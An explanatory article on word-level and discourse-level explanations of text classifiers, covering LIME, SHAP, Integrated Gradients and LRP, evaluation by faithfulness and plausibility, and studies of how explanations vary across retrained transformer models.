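# Word-level and higher-level explanations of text classifiers

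## How text classifiers are explained and how explanations are judged

A text classifier is a program that assigns a text one label from a fixed set. It may sort film reviews into positive and negative, medical abstracts by the patient's condition, or social media posts into hateful and ordinary. Most classifiers in current research are neural networks that learn the task from labelled examples, and a person cannot tell from their millions of numerical parameters why a particular review was labelled negative. Researchers in explainable AI develop methods to explain these decisions. The most common kind of explanation highlights the words that contributed most to the label. Critics argue that single words are too small a unit and propose explanations made of sentences, of clauses and the links between them, or of the passages that people themselves give as reasons.

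### From text to attributions

A program called a tokenizer first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The classifier's network turns each token into a list of numbers (its embedding), combines these lists over many layers, and outputs one score per label. The classifier predicts the label with the highest score. *More Than Words* (Zafar, Schmidt and colleagues, 2021) writes the text as a sequence of tokens $t_1, \dots, t_T$ and the score of the predicted label as $f(t)$. A word-level explanation gives each token $t_i$ a number $\phi_i$, its attribution, which represents how much that token contributed to $f(t)$. The attribution is positive if the token raised the score and negative if it lowered the score.

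Measuring a word's contribution requires comparing the text with and without that word. One can remove the word by deleting it, putting a placeholder in its slot, or replacing its embedding with zeros, and the classifier's output may differ depending on which is used. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, trace many disagreements between attribution methods to these choices and conclude that no such method is free of assumptions. The four methods below all explain a single decision of a trained classifier and differ mainly in how they make the comparison.

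### Four ways to score words

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) needs nothing from the classifier except its outputs. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced the procedure. The program makes many copies of the text and deletes a random selection of words from each. It runs the classifier on every copy and records the score. Then it fits a linear model, which predicts the score by adding up one weight for each word still present. Copies close to the original count for more in the fit than copies that have lost most of their words. In symbols, LIME looks for the linear model $g$ that minimises

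$$\sum_{z} \pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(z)-g(z')\bigr)^2$$

Here $z$ is one of the altered copies, $z'$ is a string of ones and zeros recording which words remain in it, and $\pi_x(z)$ is a weight that shrinks as $z$ differs more from the original text $x$. Limiting how many words can have a nonzero weight keeps the explanation short. The weights fitted to the words are the attributions. They only need to hold near $x$, so a word that matters a great deal in this text may matter little in the next review.

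SHAP starts from a problem in game theory: how to divide the winnings of a team fairly among its members. Lloyd Shapley's answer from 1953 was to let the members join one at a time, note how much the winnings change as each joins, and average over every possible order of joining. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, applied this to classifiers, with words as the members and the classifier's score as the winnings. If $N$ is the set of words and $v(S)$ is the score when only the words in $S$ are present, word $i$ receives

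$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(|N|-|S|-1)!}{|N|!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr]$$

The fraction is the share of all orders in which exactly the words in $S$ come before word $i$. The bracket is the marginal contribution of word $i$, which is the change from adding it to $S$.

Take a two-word review, "not good", and a classifier whose score is above zero for positive texts and below zero for negative ones. Suppose it gives 0 to an empty text, +0.8 to "good" alone, −0.2 to "not" alone, and −0.7 to "not good". Two words can arrive in only two orders:

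| Order of arrival | Change when "good" arrives | Change when "not" arrives |
|---|---|---|
| "good", then "not" | 0.8 − 0 = +0.8 | −0.7 − 0.8 = −1.5 |
| "not", then "good" | −0.7 − (−0.2) = −0.5 | −0.2 − 0 = −0.2 |
| Average | +0.15 | −0.85 |

So "good" receives +0.15 and "not" receives −0.85, which add up to −0.7, the score of the whole review. The figure for "good" is an average of two effects, because the word raises the score by 0.8 when it stands alone and lowers it by 0.5 when it follows "not". The pair scores 1.3 below the sum of the two words' separate scores, and the Shapley formula assigns half of that difference to each word.

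The attributions in the example add up exactly because Shapley values always sum to the difference between the score of the full text and the score of the empty one, a property Lundberg and Lee call local accuracy. They show that, among methods that explain a score as a sum of contributions, only Shapley values have both this property and two others: absent words receive an attribution of zero, and a word's attribution does not fall when the classifier changes so that the word contributes at least as much as before in every context. Computing Shapley values exactly requires scoring every subset of the text's tokens. A text of $T$ tokens has $2^T$ subsets, more than a billion for 30 tokens, so in practice SHAP scores a sample of subsets and estimates the rest, and two runs on the same text can disagree.

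Kernel SHAP, the version that works with any classifier, is LIME's regression with different weights, and the "not good" example shows how much the weights can matter. If LIME weights all four versions of the text equally, it also gives +0.15 for "good" and −0.85 for "not". But its fitted line includes a constant of 0.325, so it predicts −0.375 for the full review, where the classifier gave −0.7. Kernel SHAP avoids this mismatch by giving the full and empty texts infinite weight. If LIME instead gives the empty text no weight because it is so far from the full review, the line fits the other three versions perfectly, but the score for "good" changes from +0.15 to −0.5 even though the classifier is the same.

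Integrated Gradients works from inside the network. The gradient is the rate at which the score changes when one nudges an input slightly, and it seems a natural measure of importance, but it fails where the score has levelled off. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the example of a function that climbs from 0 to 1 as its input goes from 0 to 1 and stays flat from there on. At an input of 2 the gradient is zero, although the input is plainly responsible for the output. Their remedy is to start from a neutral baseline $x'$, move in a straight line to the actual input $x$, and collect the gradient all along the way:

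$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x)=(x_i-x'_i)\int_0^1\frac{\partial f\bigl(x'+\alpha(x-x')\bigr)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

For text, the inputs $x_i$ are the numbers in the tokens' embeddings, and a token's attribution is the sum of the attributions of its numbers. The baseline can be an embedding of zeros or, as in the work of Zafar and colleagues, the embedding of the "unknown word" placeholder. The attributions sum to $f(x)-f(x')$, which Sundararajan and colleagues call completeness. A program approximates the integral with 20 to 300 evaluations, far fewer than SHAP needs on a long text.

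Integrated Gradients and the Shapley formula both divide the change in score among the inputs, but they can divide it differently. For example, if the score is the smaller of two inputs, and the inputs rise from a baseline of 0 to 1 and 3, Integrated Gradients assigns the whole change to the first input because it limits the score. The Shapley formula assigns half to each. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring one answer to the other is somewhat subjective.

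Layer-wise Relevance Propagation (LRP) passes the final score backwards through the network. Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, devised it for images. The output unit begins with a relevance equal to the classifier's score. It hands this relevance down to the units that feed it, in proportion to what each of them sent up when the classifier made its decision. Each of those units does the same with its own share, until the relevance reaches the input. If unit $i$ has activation $a_i$ and its connection to unit $k$ has weight $w_{ik}$, then $i$ receives from $k$

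$$R_{i\leftarrow k}=\frac{a_i w_{ik}}{\sum_h a_h w_{hk}}\,R_k$$

The defining rule of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) is that total relevance stays the same from layer to layer. For example, if a unit with relevance 1 received inputs of 3, 2 and −1, which sum to 4, it passes back 0.75, 0.5 and −0.25, which sum to 1. In a text classifier, the relevance ends up on the embeddings, and a word's attribution is the sum of the relevance across its embedding, as in *FIND* (2020), a tool for debugging text classifiers.

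LRP needs extra rules for transformers, the type of network behind BERT and nearly all recent language models. Attention, their central operation, replaces each token's vector with a weighted mixture of the vectors of other tokens, using weights that the network computes from the text. *XAI for Transformers* (2022) treats these weights, and the scaling factors in the normalisation layers, as constants during the backward pass. A later variant, AttnLRP, splits the relevance equally between the attention weights and the vectors they multiply. Arras, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models*, point out that the constant terms in a network also absorb some relevance, so the tokens' shares match the score exactly only if those terms are zero. LRP's attributions also depend on how a network computes its result, so two networks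 with identical outputs on every possible text can receive different attributions. This cannot happen with Integrated Gradients.

### Units larger than words

The unit in these methods need not be a word. One can score a sentence by adding up its token attributions, or by running SHAP with each sentence as a single feature. Treated as a single unit, "not good" receives a score of −0.7. Phrases and sentences are easy to find in a text, but identifying clauses and the connections between them requires a theory of how the parts of a text relate.

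Of the theories of discourse structure, work on classification draws most on Rhetorical Structure Theory (RST), which William Mann and Sandra Thompson published in 1988. RST divides a text into elementary discourse units (EDUs), clause-like spans that are the smallest pieces a discourse relation can connect. A discourse relation is a link in meaning between two spans, such as contrast, cause or elaboration. In most relations, one span, the nucleus, matters more to the writer's purpose, and the other, the satellite, supports it. Joined spans form larger spans, which are joined in turn to form a tree that covers the whole text.

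Ji and Smith (2017), in *Neural Discourse Structure for Text Categorization*, parse a short restaurant review by hand:

| EDU | Text | Place in the tree |
|---|---|---|
| A | Although the food was amazing | Nucleus of an elaboration; A and B together contrast with the rest |
| B | and I was in love with the spicy pork burrito, | Satellite: elaborates on A |
| C | the service was really awful. | Nucleus of the whole review |
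| D | We watched our waiter serve himself many drinks. | Satellite: explains C |
| E | He kept running into the bathroom | With F, satellite: explains C |
| F | instead of grabbing our bill. | With E, satellite: explains C |

At the top of the tree is a contrast, with C to F as its nucleus and the praise in A and B as its satellite. Within the nucleus, D and the pair E–F both support C. Following the nucleus at every step from the top leads to C, which alone is enough to label the review negative. Counting pleasant and unpleasant words instead would set "amazing" and "love" against "awful".

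The word "Although" is a discourse connective, which tells the reader that a contrast is coming. Many relations have no such signal. Nothing between C and D marks D as an explanation of C, so the reader has to infer it. This is one reason people disagree about relations. Zhu, Pan and colleagues (2020) group the relations into 18 types in *Examining the rhetorical capacities of neural language models*. They put human accuracy at naming the relation at only 65.8%, and that of the best automatic parsers of the time at slightly above 60%. Their parser cut film reviews into EDUs averaging between eight and nine words.

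An RST tree describes the text, not the classifier. Although C is the nucleus of the review, a given classifier may not have relied on it. Using the tree to explain a decision also requires measuring what each unit or relation contributed to that decision.

### Three standards for an explanation

*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) distinguishes three standards for judging an explanation: faithfulness, or how accurately it reflects what the classifier actually used; plausibility, or how understandable and convincing people find it; and utility, or whether it helps someone reach a goal. A faithful explanation may not be plausible. *Exploring the Trade-off Between Model Performance and Explanation Plausibility of Text Classifiers* (Resck, Raimundo and Poco, 2024) describes two hypothetical explanations of a positive film review, one highlighting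 the words a reader would expect and the other highlighting irrelevant words. Both may be faithful, because a classifier can reach the right label by relying on irrelevant words, which a faithful explanation would then highlight.

Researchers usually measure plausibility by comparing explanations with human rationales, the parts of a text that people mark as the reason for a label. For a favourable film review, a rationale might be "great movie". *ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019) brings together seven datasets with such markings. Annotators agreed well but not perfectly, scoring 0.71 for film reviews and 0.62 for yes/no questions about Wikipedia passages, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Many rationales are also incomplete by design, since an annotator may mark only enough text to justify the label. An explanation that picks out a second, equally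 good reason then scores lower. To reduce this problem, the researchers had annotators mark all the supporting evidence in part of the test data.

The benchmark has several measures of overlap between an explanation and the text an annotator marked. Intersection over union divides the number of tokens that two spans share by the total number of distinct tokens they cover, and a result above one half counts as a match. Token F1 is the harmonic mean of precision, the share of highlighted tokens that the annotator also marked, and recall, the share of the annotator's tokens that were highlighted. For explanations that give each token a graded score, the benchmark uses the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC), which is high when the tokens that people marked rank above the rest.

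Faithfulness is harder to measure, because nobody has a record of the classifier's true reasons. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argue that human judgement should not be used to measure it, because people who could tell whether an explanation matched the classifier's workings would not need the explanation. To show the danger of confusing faithfulness with how convincing an explanation is, they give the example of a judge who consults a program that predicts reoffending. An explanation that convinces the judge but misrepresents the program may be worse than having no explanation.

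The usual substitute is to edit the text and watch the classifier. Let $m(x)$ be the probability that the classifier gives to its chosen label for text $x$, and let $r$ be the part of the text that the explanation selects. DeYoung and colleagues define

$$\text{comprehensiveness}=m(x)-m(x\setminus r)$$

$$\text{sufficiency}=m(x)-m(r)$$

where $x\setminus r$ is the text with the selected part removed. Comprehensiveness is the fall in probability when the explanation goes, so higher is better. Sufficiency is the fall when only the explanation stays, so lower is better. Some papers, including that of Resck and colleagues, reverse the sign of sufficiency to make higher values better on both, and a reader who compares figures has to check which version is in use.

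Sufficiency and comprehensiveness reveal different faults. Suppose a review contains two glowing sentences, either of which is enough for the classifier to label the review positive, and the explanation selects only one. When the classifier is given that sentence alone, the probability barely drops, perhaps from 0.95 to 0.94, so sufficiency is an excellent 0.01. When that sentence is removed from the full review, the probability only falls to 0.93, so comprehensiveness is a poor 0.02, because the explanation missed the other sentence that supports the prediction.

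Attributions grade every token, so an evaluator must first decide how many to select. ERASER selects the top 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50 per cent and averages the results, a summary called the area over the perturbation curve (AOPC). On film reviews, with a classifier built on BERT, LIME reached a comprehensiveness of 0.187 and a sufficiency of 0.093, while randomly assigned scores reached 0.058 and 0.330. Ranking tokens by the network's attention weights gave 0.129 and 0.097. Attention was therefore less faithful than LIME by both measures, but it was more plausible, agreeing better with the human rationales (an AUPRC of 0.417 against 0.280 for LIME).

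A known weakness of these tests is that a text with half its words missing is unlike anything in the classifier's training data, so the probability may drop because the input is strange, even if the missing words were not the reasons for the label. Sundararajan and colleagues distrusted such tests altogether for this reason. Jacovi and Goldberg add that deletion tests assume the parts of a text contribute independently of one another, an assumption that the four scores for "not good" already violate. Sun treats comprehensiveness and sufficiency as diagnostic tests of particular kinds of dependence, to be read alongside other evidence, which seems about right. Large gaps from the random baseline are informative, but small gaps between two methods may not be.

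An explanation's usefulness depends on the task. Experimenters may ask people to predict the classifier's output, or to label the text correctly themselves, and compare their accuracy and speed with and without the explanation. Success at such a task does not show that the explanation was faithful, as Jacovi and Goldberg illustrate with a thought experiment. A system highlights random content words whenever the classifier is right and random punctuation marks whenever it is wrong. Users soon learn to trust the highlights that look sensible and reject the others, so they make better decisions, although the highlights have nothing to do with how the classifier decided. More commonly, an explanation is faithful but not useful. For example, an attribution that spreads small, accurate scores over several hundred words may be perfectly faithful but leave the reader with no better understanding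 of the classifier.

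## The case for highlighting words

A text classifier receives only tokens, so a contrast between two clauses or a sarcastic tone can affect the label only through the tokens that express it. Defenders of word-level explanations therefore start from the tokens. In *The elephant in the interpretability room*, Bastings and Filippova (2020) examined work that uses attention weights as explanations. They found that the goal, stated or not, was often to identify which input tokens mattered most to a prediction, and that the implied user was the model's developer. For that goal and user, they recommend methods that score the input directly. A developer who sees that a film-review classifier relies on a director's name can delete the name, run the classifier again and check whether the score changes.

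Word-level explanations are also simpler to produce. LIME and Kernel SHAP work with any classifier, and the usual attribution methods do not require a theory of how texts are organised. A discourse-level explanation usually needs a parser as well, and the parser's frequent mistakes carry over into the explanation.

Readers can also add up word scores to score phrases, sentences or paragraphs, but they cannot recover word scores from a sentence's total. However, the sum may differ from the score the larger unit would receive if scored directly. Suppose a classifier adds 1 to its score only when three particular words are all present. The Shapley formula gives each word one third, so the scores in a phrase containing two of them add up to two thirds. If the phrase is instead scored as a single unit, it receives one half and the remaining word receives the other half. Both divisions account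 for the whole score, and the choice between them depends on whether one thinks the classifier treats the phrase as one unit or as two separate words.

### Word scores compared with rules

Cesarini, Malandri and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI for Text Classification*, compared word scores with rule-based explanations, such as "if the review contains these words, it is positive". They used 50,000 film reviews from IMDB and a linear support vector classifier. The classifier gives each word in its vocabulary a fixed weight and adds up the weights of the words in a review, ignoring their order. It labelled 86% of the test reviews correctly.

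In one test, they altered sets of words in a review and checked whether the change in the classifier's output was proportional to the sum of those words' attributions. With a vocabulary of 1,000 words, the correlation was 0.91 for LIME, 0.78 for SHAP and 0.95 for QII, a related method. With only ten words, LIME's correlation was −0.02 because any given review contained few of them. With 10,000 words, LIME's correlation was 0.92 and it took about a second per review, while SHAP ran out of memory.

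They also trained simple models to copy the classifier's predictions across all reviews. The share of reviews on which the copy agreed with the original is called its fidelity:

| Copy of the classifier | What it consists of | 10 words | 100 words | 1,000 words | 10,000 words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | A weight for each word | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Naive Bayes | A weight for each word | 0.86 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.87 |
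| Decision tree | 20 rules | 0.88 | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.76 |
| BRCG | One or two short rules | 0.55 | 0.63 | 0.62 | Too slow to run |
| Random rules | 100 rules | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.50 |

Cesarini and colleagues conclude that feature-based explanations, here word scores, have higher fidelity than rules. That result is close to inevitable for this classifier. It sums word weights, as logistic regression does, so logistic regression can copy it almost perfectly, while twenty rules cannot reproduce a sum over thousands of words. The finding concerns an older generation of text classifiers and is weak evidence about transformers, in which "not" can reverse the effect of "good".

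Although word scores had higher fidelity, rules shortened response times more when 42 people labelled reviews with and without explanations. The most useful rules came from Anchors, a method that looks for a few words that are enough to determine the prediction. Yet when asked which explanation they trusted most, 27 of 39 people chose the words from logistic regression and only one chose Anchors. Several said they wanted words related to films.

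### When one word decides the label

A fair test of word-level explanations for transformers needs a task where the reason for the label is known in advance. Loncour, Bogaert and Standaert (2026), in *Sensivity of LLMs' Explanations to the Training Randomness*, built one from 10,000 ten-word sentences. The two classes differ only in that every sentence in one contains the name "John" and every sentence in the other contains "James".

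Loncour (2025) describes the care this took in *Explainability and machine learning (for text)*, the master's thesis behind the paper. Sentences collected because they contain "positive" or "negative" also differ in their other words, which gives the classifier extra clues. Even sentences collected for the names "John" and "James" differ in this way. Loncour therefore took one set of sentences with the name blanked out and filled the blank with each name in turn.

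The researchers then fine-tuned RoBERTa, a transformer already trained on general English text, 200 times on the same data. They changed only the random seed, which controls the order of the training examples, which units the training procedure temporarily switches off, and the starting values of the final layer. They kept 100 equivalent models, meaning models whose accuracy did not differ significantly, and explained only sentences on which all 100 agreed. LRP produced the explanations, giving 100 lists of $n$ scores for a sentence of $n$ words.

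To measure how similar the lists are, one takes each model's list and computes its correlation with the average list of the other models. The mean of these correlations is the stability of the explanation for that text:

$$\text{stability}=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\operatorname{corr}\Bigl(e_j,\ \frac{1}{m-1}\sum_{k\neq j}e_k\Bigr)$$

Here $e_j$ is the list of scores for model $j$, and $m$ is the number of models. A value of 1 means all models distribute importance in the same pattern, and random scores would give a value near 0.

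All the models labelled every test sentence correctly, and stability was close to 1. LRP gave a high score to the name and almost nothing to the other nine words. In the thesis, Loncour found that the highest-scoring word in each of 100 sentences was the same for all 100 models.

This is good evidence for LRP because LRP could have failed the test. The name is the only clue, so a classifier that is always right must be using it, and an explanation that highlighted another word would have been wrong. However, Bogaert (2025) cautions in *Explanation Sensitivity to the Training Randomness in Text Classification Transformers* that near-perfect stability does not prove that the method reflects the model's behaviour. A method that highlighted every proper name, regardless of how the classifier used it, would also have passed.

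Even here, the explanations contained some noise. When Loncour and colleagues shuffled the words of each sentence and retrained the models, stability fell slightly but significantly for all but one of the 80 sentences they compared, although word order has no bearing on the task. They suspect that transformers keep registering small relations between words even when these are irrelevant. Longer texts also gave less stable explanations. In a fifty-word text, the name still ranked first, but more irrelevant words received small, erratic scores.

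Adding a full stop to the end of every sentence had a similar effect. The last word scored higher than before, although the full stop appeared in both classes and so could not help tell them apart. Bogaert and Loncour both refer to earlier work suggesting that parts of a transformer with no useful computation to perform attend to punctuation or special separator tokens. Small scores on punctuation in a highlighted text therefore deserve some suspicion.

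### Absent words and scattered clues

In another version of the task, the first class still contained "John", but a random common word replaced "James" in the second. The models again reached perfect accuracy. LRP worked as before for sentences with "John". For sentences without it, stability fell to about 0.7, because the correct reason for the label was the absence of "John", and LRP can only score words that are in the sentence.

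Other attribution methods face the same difficulty. For example, a classifier that only checks for "John" gives the same score to every text without that name, including an empty one. If a sentence doesn't contain "John", adding its words to an empty text never changes the score, so every Shapley value is zero. These values accurately describe what the words contributed, but a reader can't learn from them why the sentence received its label.

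A stability of 0.7 is still well above chance. Loncour suggests this is because the supposedly empty class contained a clue. The random replacement word had the highest average score in these sentences. It leaves an obvious flaw, as in "be is going to the beach", and Loncour infers that the models had learned to detect it. Loncour then deleted the name from fifty-word texts without replacing it. Stability averaged about 0.6 and fell as low as 0.45, and the high scores no longer clustered around the gap. Loncour concludes that LRP is not suited to texts without a distinguishing word.

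The correlation probably exaggerates the disagreement somewhat. It does not reflect the size of the differences between scores, so trivial fluctuations can lower it when all the scores in a sentence are nearly equal. But the underlying problem is real, and it also occurs outside artificial sentences. Loncour gives the example of a classifier that must recognise neutral film reviews, which stand out mainly because they lack strong praise or criticism.

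Loncour and colleagues also compared two realistic tasks:

| | Astrophysics or mathematics | News or opinion |
|---|---|---|
| Texts | 10,000 abstracts of scientific papers | 10,000 French press articles |
| Average length | 148 tokens | 339 tokens |
| Model | RoBERTa | CamemBERT, its French counterpart |
| Accuracy | 99.8% | About 96% |
| Stability of explanations | Higher | Lower |

They attribute the gap to vocabulary. An abstract about galaxies and one about number theory share few technical terms, so a handful of words are enough to tell them apart. News and opinion pieces can cover the same events in many of the same words, so distinguishing them may depend more on how the words relate to one another.

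The comparison cannot establish this, because the tasks also differ in length and language, as the paper acknowledges. Length could well be the cause, since explanations were already less stable for Loncour's fifty-word sentences than for the ten-word ones. Difficulty seems less likely, because even the trivial task of checking for "John" produced unstable explanations for one class. In the thesis, Loncour also compared the press articles with French film reviews, cutting both to fifty words, and concluded that task difficulty and explanation stability are not linked.

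These experiments fit a fairly simple account of when highlighting works. If one or a few words decide the label, a list of word scores can give the whole reason, and separately trained models produce much the same list. If the label depends on something missing from the text, there is no word to highlight for it. If it depends on many weak clues together, the scores have to divide their joint effect among the words, and each model may divide it differently.

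A defender of word-level explanations can reply that instability is not a fault in the explanation, because two models can reach the same label for different reasons, and a faithful method should then give different highlights. Loncour and colleagues leave open how stability relates to faithfulness. The reply is sound as far as it goes, but it means that the highlights describe one trained model and may not show which words distinguish opinion from news in general. The researchers propose studying the distribution of explanations across many models, which they admit gives the reader more to interpret.

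### Leaving the higher level to an expert

Another defence is that a knowledgeable reader can fill in what a list of words leaves out. In *Explaining Explanations*, Escouflaire, Bogaert and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned CamemBERT to separate French news from opinion and computed LRP scores for 1,000 test articles. They ranked the tokens with the highest scores and read the highlighted articles closely using discourse analysis, the branch of linguistics that studies how texts work in their social setting.

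The high-scoring tokens in news articles were signs of reported speech and references to time. In opinion pieces they were expressive punctuation, evaluative adjectives and first-person pronouns. *Mieux comprendre pour mieux classer*, an undated poster by an overlapping group (Escouflaire, Bogaert and colleagues), lists the ten words with the highest average scores for each class. The news words are three days of the week, five verbs of speaking or explaining such as *souligne* ("stresses"), *selon* ("according to"), and AFP, the French news agency. The opinion list is less uniform and includes *idéologie*, *humour*, *vrai* ("true") and *bref* ("in short").

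An analyst of journalism can explain why "Thursday" should make an article news, where a layperson may see little reason. In *Automated text classification of opinion vs. news French press articles*, Escouflaire, Descampe and Fairon (2024) draw on the sociologist Gaye Tuchman's account of objectivity as a "strategic ritual", in which reporters learn to conceal their opinions by naming their sources, choosing neutral vocabulary and avoiding figurative language. On this reading, *selon* and AFP belong together because both attribute a statement to someone other than the journalist. The classifier's evidence is still words, which the expert interprets. Escouflaire and colleagues argue that adding this kind of expertise makes explanations more nuanced and easier to read.

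The groupings have some value for telling news from opinion. The poster also describes a simpler classifier built on linguistic rules. Its accuracy rose by 1.2%, to 88.2%, when the researchers added three variables based on patterns they had seen in CamemBERT's highlights.

That result does not show that CamemBERT uses the same categories. LRP gives separate scores to *jeudi* ("Thursday") and *vendredi* ("Friday"), and the scores don't show whether the network treats the two words as members of one category. A classifier that had memorised a list of words common in news could produce the same highlights as one that had learned something about reported speech. The analyst supplies the category, and another analyst could group the same words differently. "Thursday" might count as a reference to time, a sign of a news agency's house style, or an artefact of how the corpus was assembled.

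Further experiments could separate some of these readings. An analyst could replace a familiar reporting verb with a rare one that never appeared in the training articles, or replace "Thursday" with an equally precise date, and see whether the classifier's score holds. This would test the analyst's interpretation, which the highlights alone cannot do. The analyst would also need to repeat the experiments on several equivalent models, because averaging over 1,000 articles evens out the peculiarities of individual texts but not those of a particular training run. A model from a different run might produce different highlighted words.

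## The case against highlighting words

Critics of word-level explanations object that a single score per word cannot show how words combine, that retraining the classifier changes the scores, that different attribution methods give conflicting scores, and that readers misinterpret the highlighting. Only the first problem comes directly from using words as units. The other three arise mostly from the training, the attribution method or the display, so switching to sentences or clauses would not remove them.

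### One score per word

Most readers would call the sentence "Although the acting is superb, the plot is dull" negative, because the writer concedes the good acting before giving the verdict. "Although the plot is dull, the acting is superb" contains the same words but is positive, because "although" now introduces the criticism instead of the praise.

Suppose a classifier has learned this rule. "Superb" adds 1 to its score, "dull" subtracts 1, and together they cancel out. When "although" is also present, the main clause prevails, so the score is −0.9 for the original sentence and +0.9 with the clauses swapped. In the original sentence, the −0.9 appears only when all three words are there, and the Shapley formula therefore gives each of them a third of it. Now compare a cruder classifier that ignores word order and adds up fixed weights:

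| | Classifier sensitive to the concession | Classifier with fixed word weights |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution of "although" | −0.3 | −0.3 |
| Attribution of "superb" | +0.7 | +0.7 |
| Attribution of "dull" | −1.3 | −1.3 |
| Score of the original sentence | −0.9 | −0.9 |
| Score with the clauses swapped | +0.9 | −0.9 |

The highlighted sentence looks the same for both classifiers, although swapping the clauses reverses the label of one and not the other. The formula splits a joint effect among single words, as it did with "not good", and the reader cannot recover that effect from the highlighting. *Explanation sensitivity to the randomness of large language models* (Bogaert, de Marneffe and colleagues, 2024) likewise argues that highlighting in general cannot show long-range dependencies, or relations of syntax and meaning between parts of a text, even when these decide the label.

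A defender of highlighting words can reply by also scoring combinations of words. A Shapley interaction value measures what a pair of words contributes beyond what each contributes separately. In the example, each pair has a joint effect of zero when the third word is missing and −0.9 when it is present, which averages to −0.45. Every interaction is zero for the classifier with fixed weights, so interaction values distinguish the two classifiers while keeping words as the units.

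A press article of 339 tokens contains 57,291 pairs of tokens, which is too many to display, and calculating the interaction for every pair takes a lot of computation. Using the attention weights that a transformer already computes for each pair would take less, but in a preliminary look at sample sentences, *Integrating attention into explanation frameworks for language and vision transformers* (2025) found only weak and inconsistent correlations between attention weights and Shapley interaction values.

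Clauses make the problem smaller, but scoring each clause is not enough. In the original sentence, the classifier sensitive to the concession gives +0.55 to the "although" clause and −1.45 to the main clause. A classifier that gave "dull" more weight than "superb" could produce the same two scores. To show the effect of the concession, an explanation must also score the link between the clauses, which is −0.9 for the first classifier and zero for one that adds up word weights. The main advantage of larger units is that they leave fewer links to score, only one in this case, but an explanation must include those links as well as the units to benefit.

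### Scores that change with the training run

Separately trained models produced nearly identical explanations when a single name decided the label. Press articles are a harder case. In the study just mentioned, first published in French in 2023, Bogaert and colleagues fine-tuned CamemBERT 200 times to separate news from opinion, changing only the random seed. They used 8,000 articles from the Belgian public broadcaster RTBF. Accuracy ranged from 93.1% to 96.6%, and the 100 best models, all at 95.4% or above, were equivalent on the 1,000 test articles.

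The researchers then chose two short news texts and used LRP to explain the label with each of the 100 models. They divided the explanations into two groups of 50, correlated the groups, and repeated this with 10,000 different divisions. The correlation was only 0.15 for one text and 0.42 for the other.

In a passage about a parliamentary motion, for example, the strongest highlights fell on punctuation, conjunctions and quotation marks with two of the seeds. With a third, they fell on the political actors: "parties", "government" and "the European Union". All three models labelled the passage correctly. Depending on the seed, someone who saw only one of these explanations might conclude that the classifier relies on sentence structure or on political vocabulary. Bogaert and colleagues give the example of an automated court ruling for which a litigant could receive many quite different explanations,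 with no basis for choosing among them.

To measure the problem, Bogaert and Standaert (2024), in *A Question on the Explainability of Large Language Models*, first set out what a conventional highlighted text assumes:

- It is word-level, so it does not score pairs or longer combinations of words.
- It is univariate, which means that each word has only one score. A quotation mark might matter both as a sign of reported speech and as a sign of irony, but a univariate explanation merges the two.
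- Its analysis is first-order, which means that only the average score across equivalent models counts as information. Any spread around the average counts as noise, even if it reflects several legitimate readings of the text.

They provisionally assume that this average is all that readers can understand, and ask how much information it carries. Let $a_{j,i}$ be the score that model $j$ gives to word $i$. The signal $S$ and the noise $N$ are

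$$S=\operatorname{Var}_{i}\bigl(\operatorname{E}_{j}[a_{j,i}]\bigr),\qquad N=\operatorname{E}_{i}\bigl[\operatorname{Var}_{j}(a_{j,i})\bigr]$$

where $\operatorname{E}$ is an average and $\operatorname{Var}$ a variance, taken over words $i$ or models $j$. The signal is large when the average explanation singles out some words clearly. The noise is large when the score of the same word changes a lot from model to model. The signal-to-noise ratio is $S/N$.

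For example, suppose one model gives two words scores of 0.9 and 0.1, and another gives them 0.3 and 0.7. The average scores are 0.6 and 0.4, so the signal is 0.01. Each word's score has a variance of 0.09 between the models, so the noise is 0.09 and the ratio is about 0.11. Each model scores one word well above the other, but the average scores are much closer together.

Bogaert and Standaert explained 20 press articles, ten with fewer than 50 words and ten with more than 400, using 100 equivalent CamemBERT models. In the examples they report, the signal-to-noise ratio was about 0.25, so the noise was about four times the signal. Averaging over $m$ models divides the noise by $m$, so reducing it to a tenth of the signal would take about 40 models. Training them would take more than five hours on one graphics processor, at the eight minutes per model reported in the earlier journalism study.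 For much larger models, repeated training could require too much computation to be practical.

The researchers compared CamemBERT with a logistic regression on 18 linguistic features, such as the proportions of adjectives, first-person pronouns and exclamation marks. Training the logistic regression always led to the same solution, so its explanations had zero noise. They also had more signal, because they highlighted fewer words with more contrast. CamemBERT's explanations still had less signal after the researchers made both models' explanations highlight the same number of words and scaled the scores to sum to one.

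The noise result is sound, but choosing a model with a single best solution nearly guarantees it. The signal result is harder to interpret because the explanations came from different methods. The researchers used LRP for CamemBERT, while the method for the simpler model assigns zero to every word outside that model's features, which automatically creates contrast. The simpler model is also less accurate than CamemBERT, at about 89% against 96%. In the journalism study, a nearly identical version of the simpler model fell to 76.8% on articles from another newspaper, *Le Soir*, where the best CamemBERT model reached 90.5%.

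In *Consolidating Explanation Stability Metrics*, Bogaert, Descampe and Standaert later pointed out a flaw in the ratio itself. If one model scores four words 2, 3, 4 and 5, and another scores them 0, 1, 2 and 3, the two models rank the words identically and their scores have a correlation of 1. Exchanging the two models' scores for the second and fourth words gives 2, 1, 4, 3 and 0, 3, 2, 5. Each word's average and variance across the models stay the same, so signal and noise do not change, but the correlation drops to 0.12. Bogaert and colleagues therefore recommend the correlation-based measure of stability that Loncour and colleagues used.

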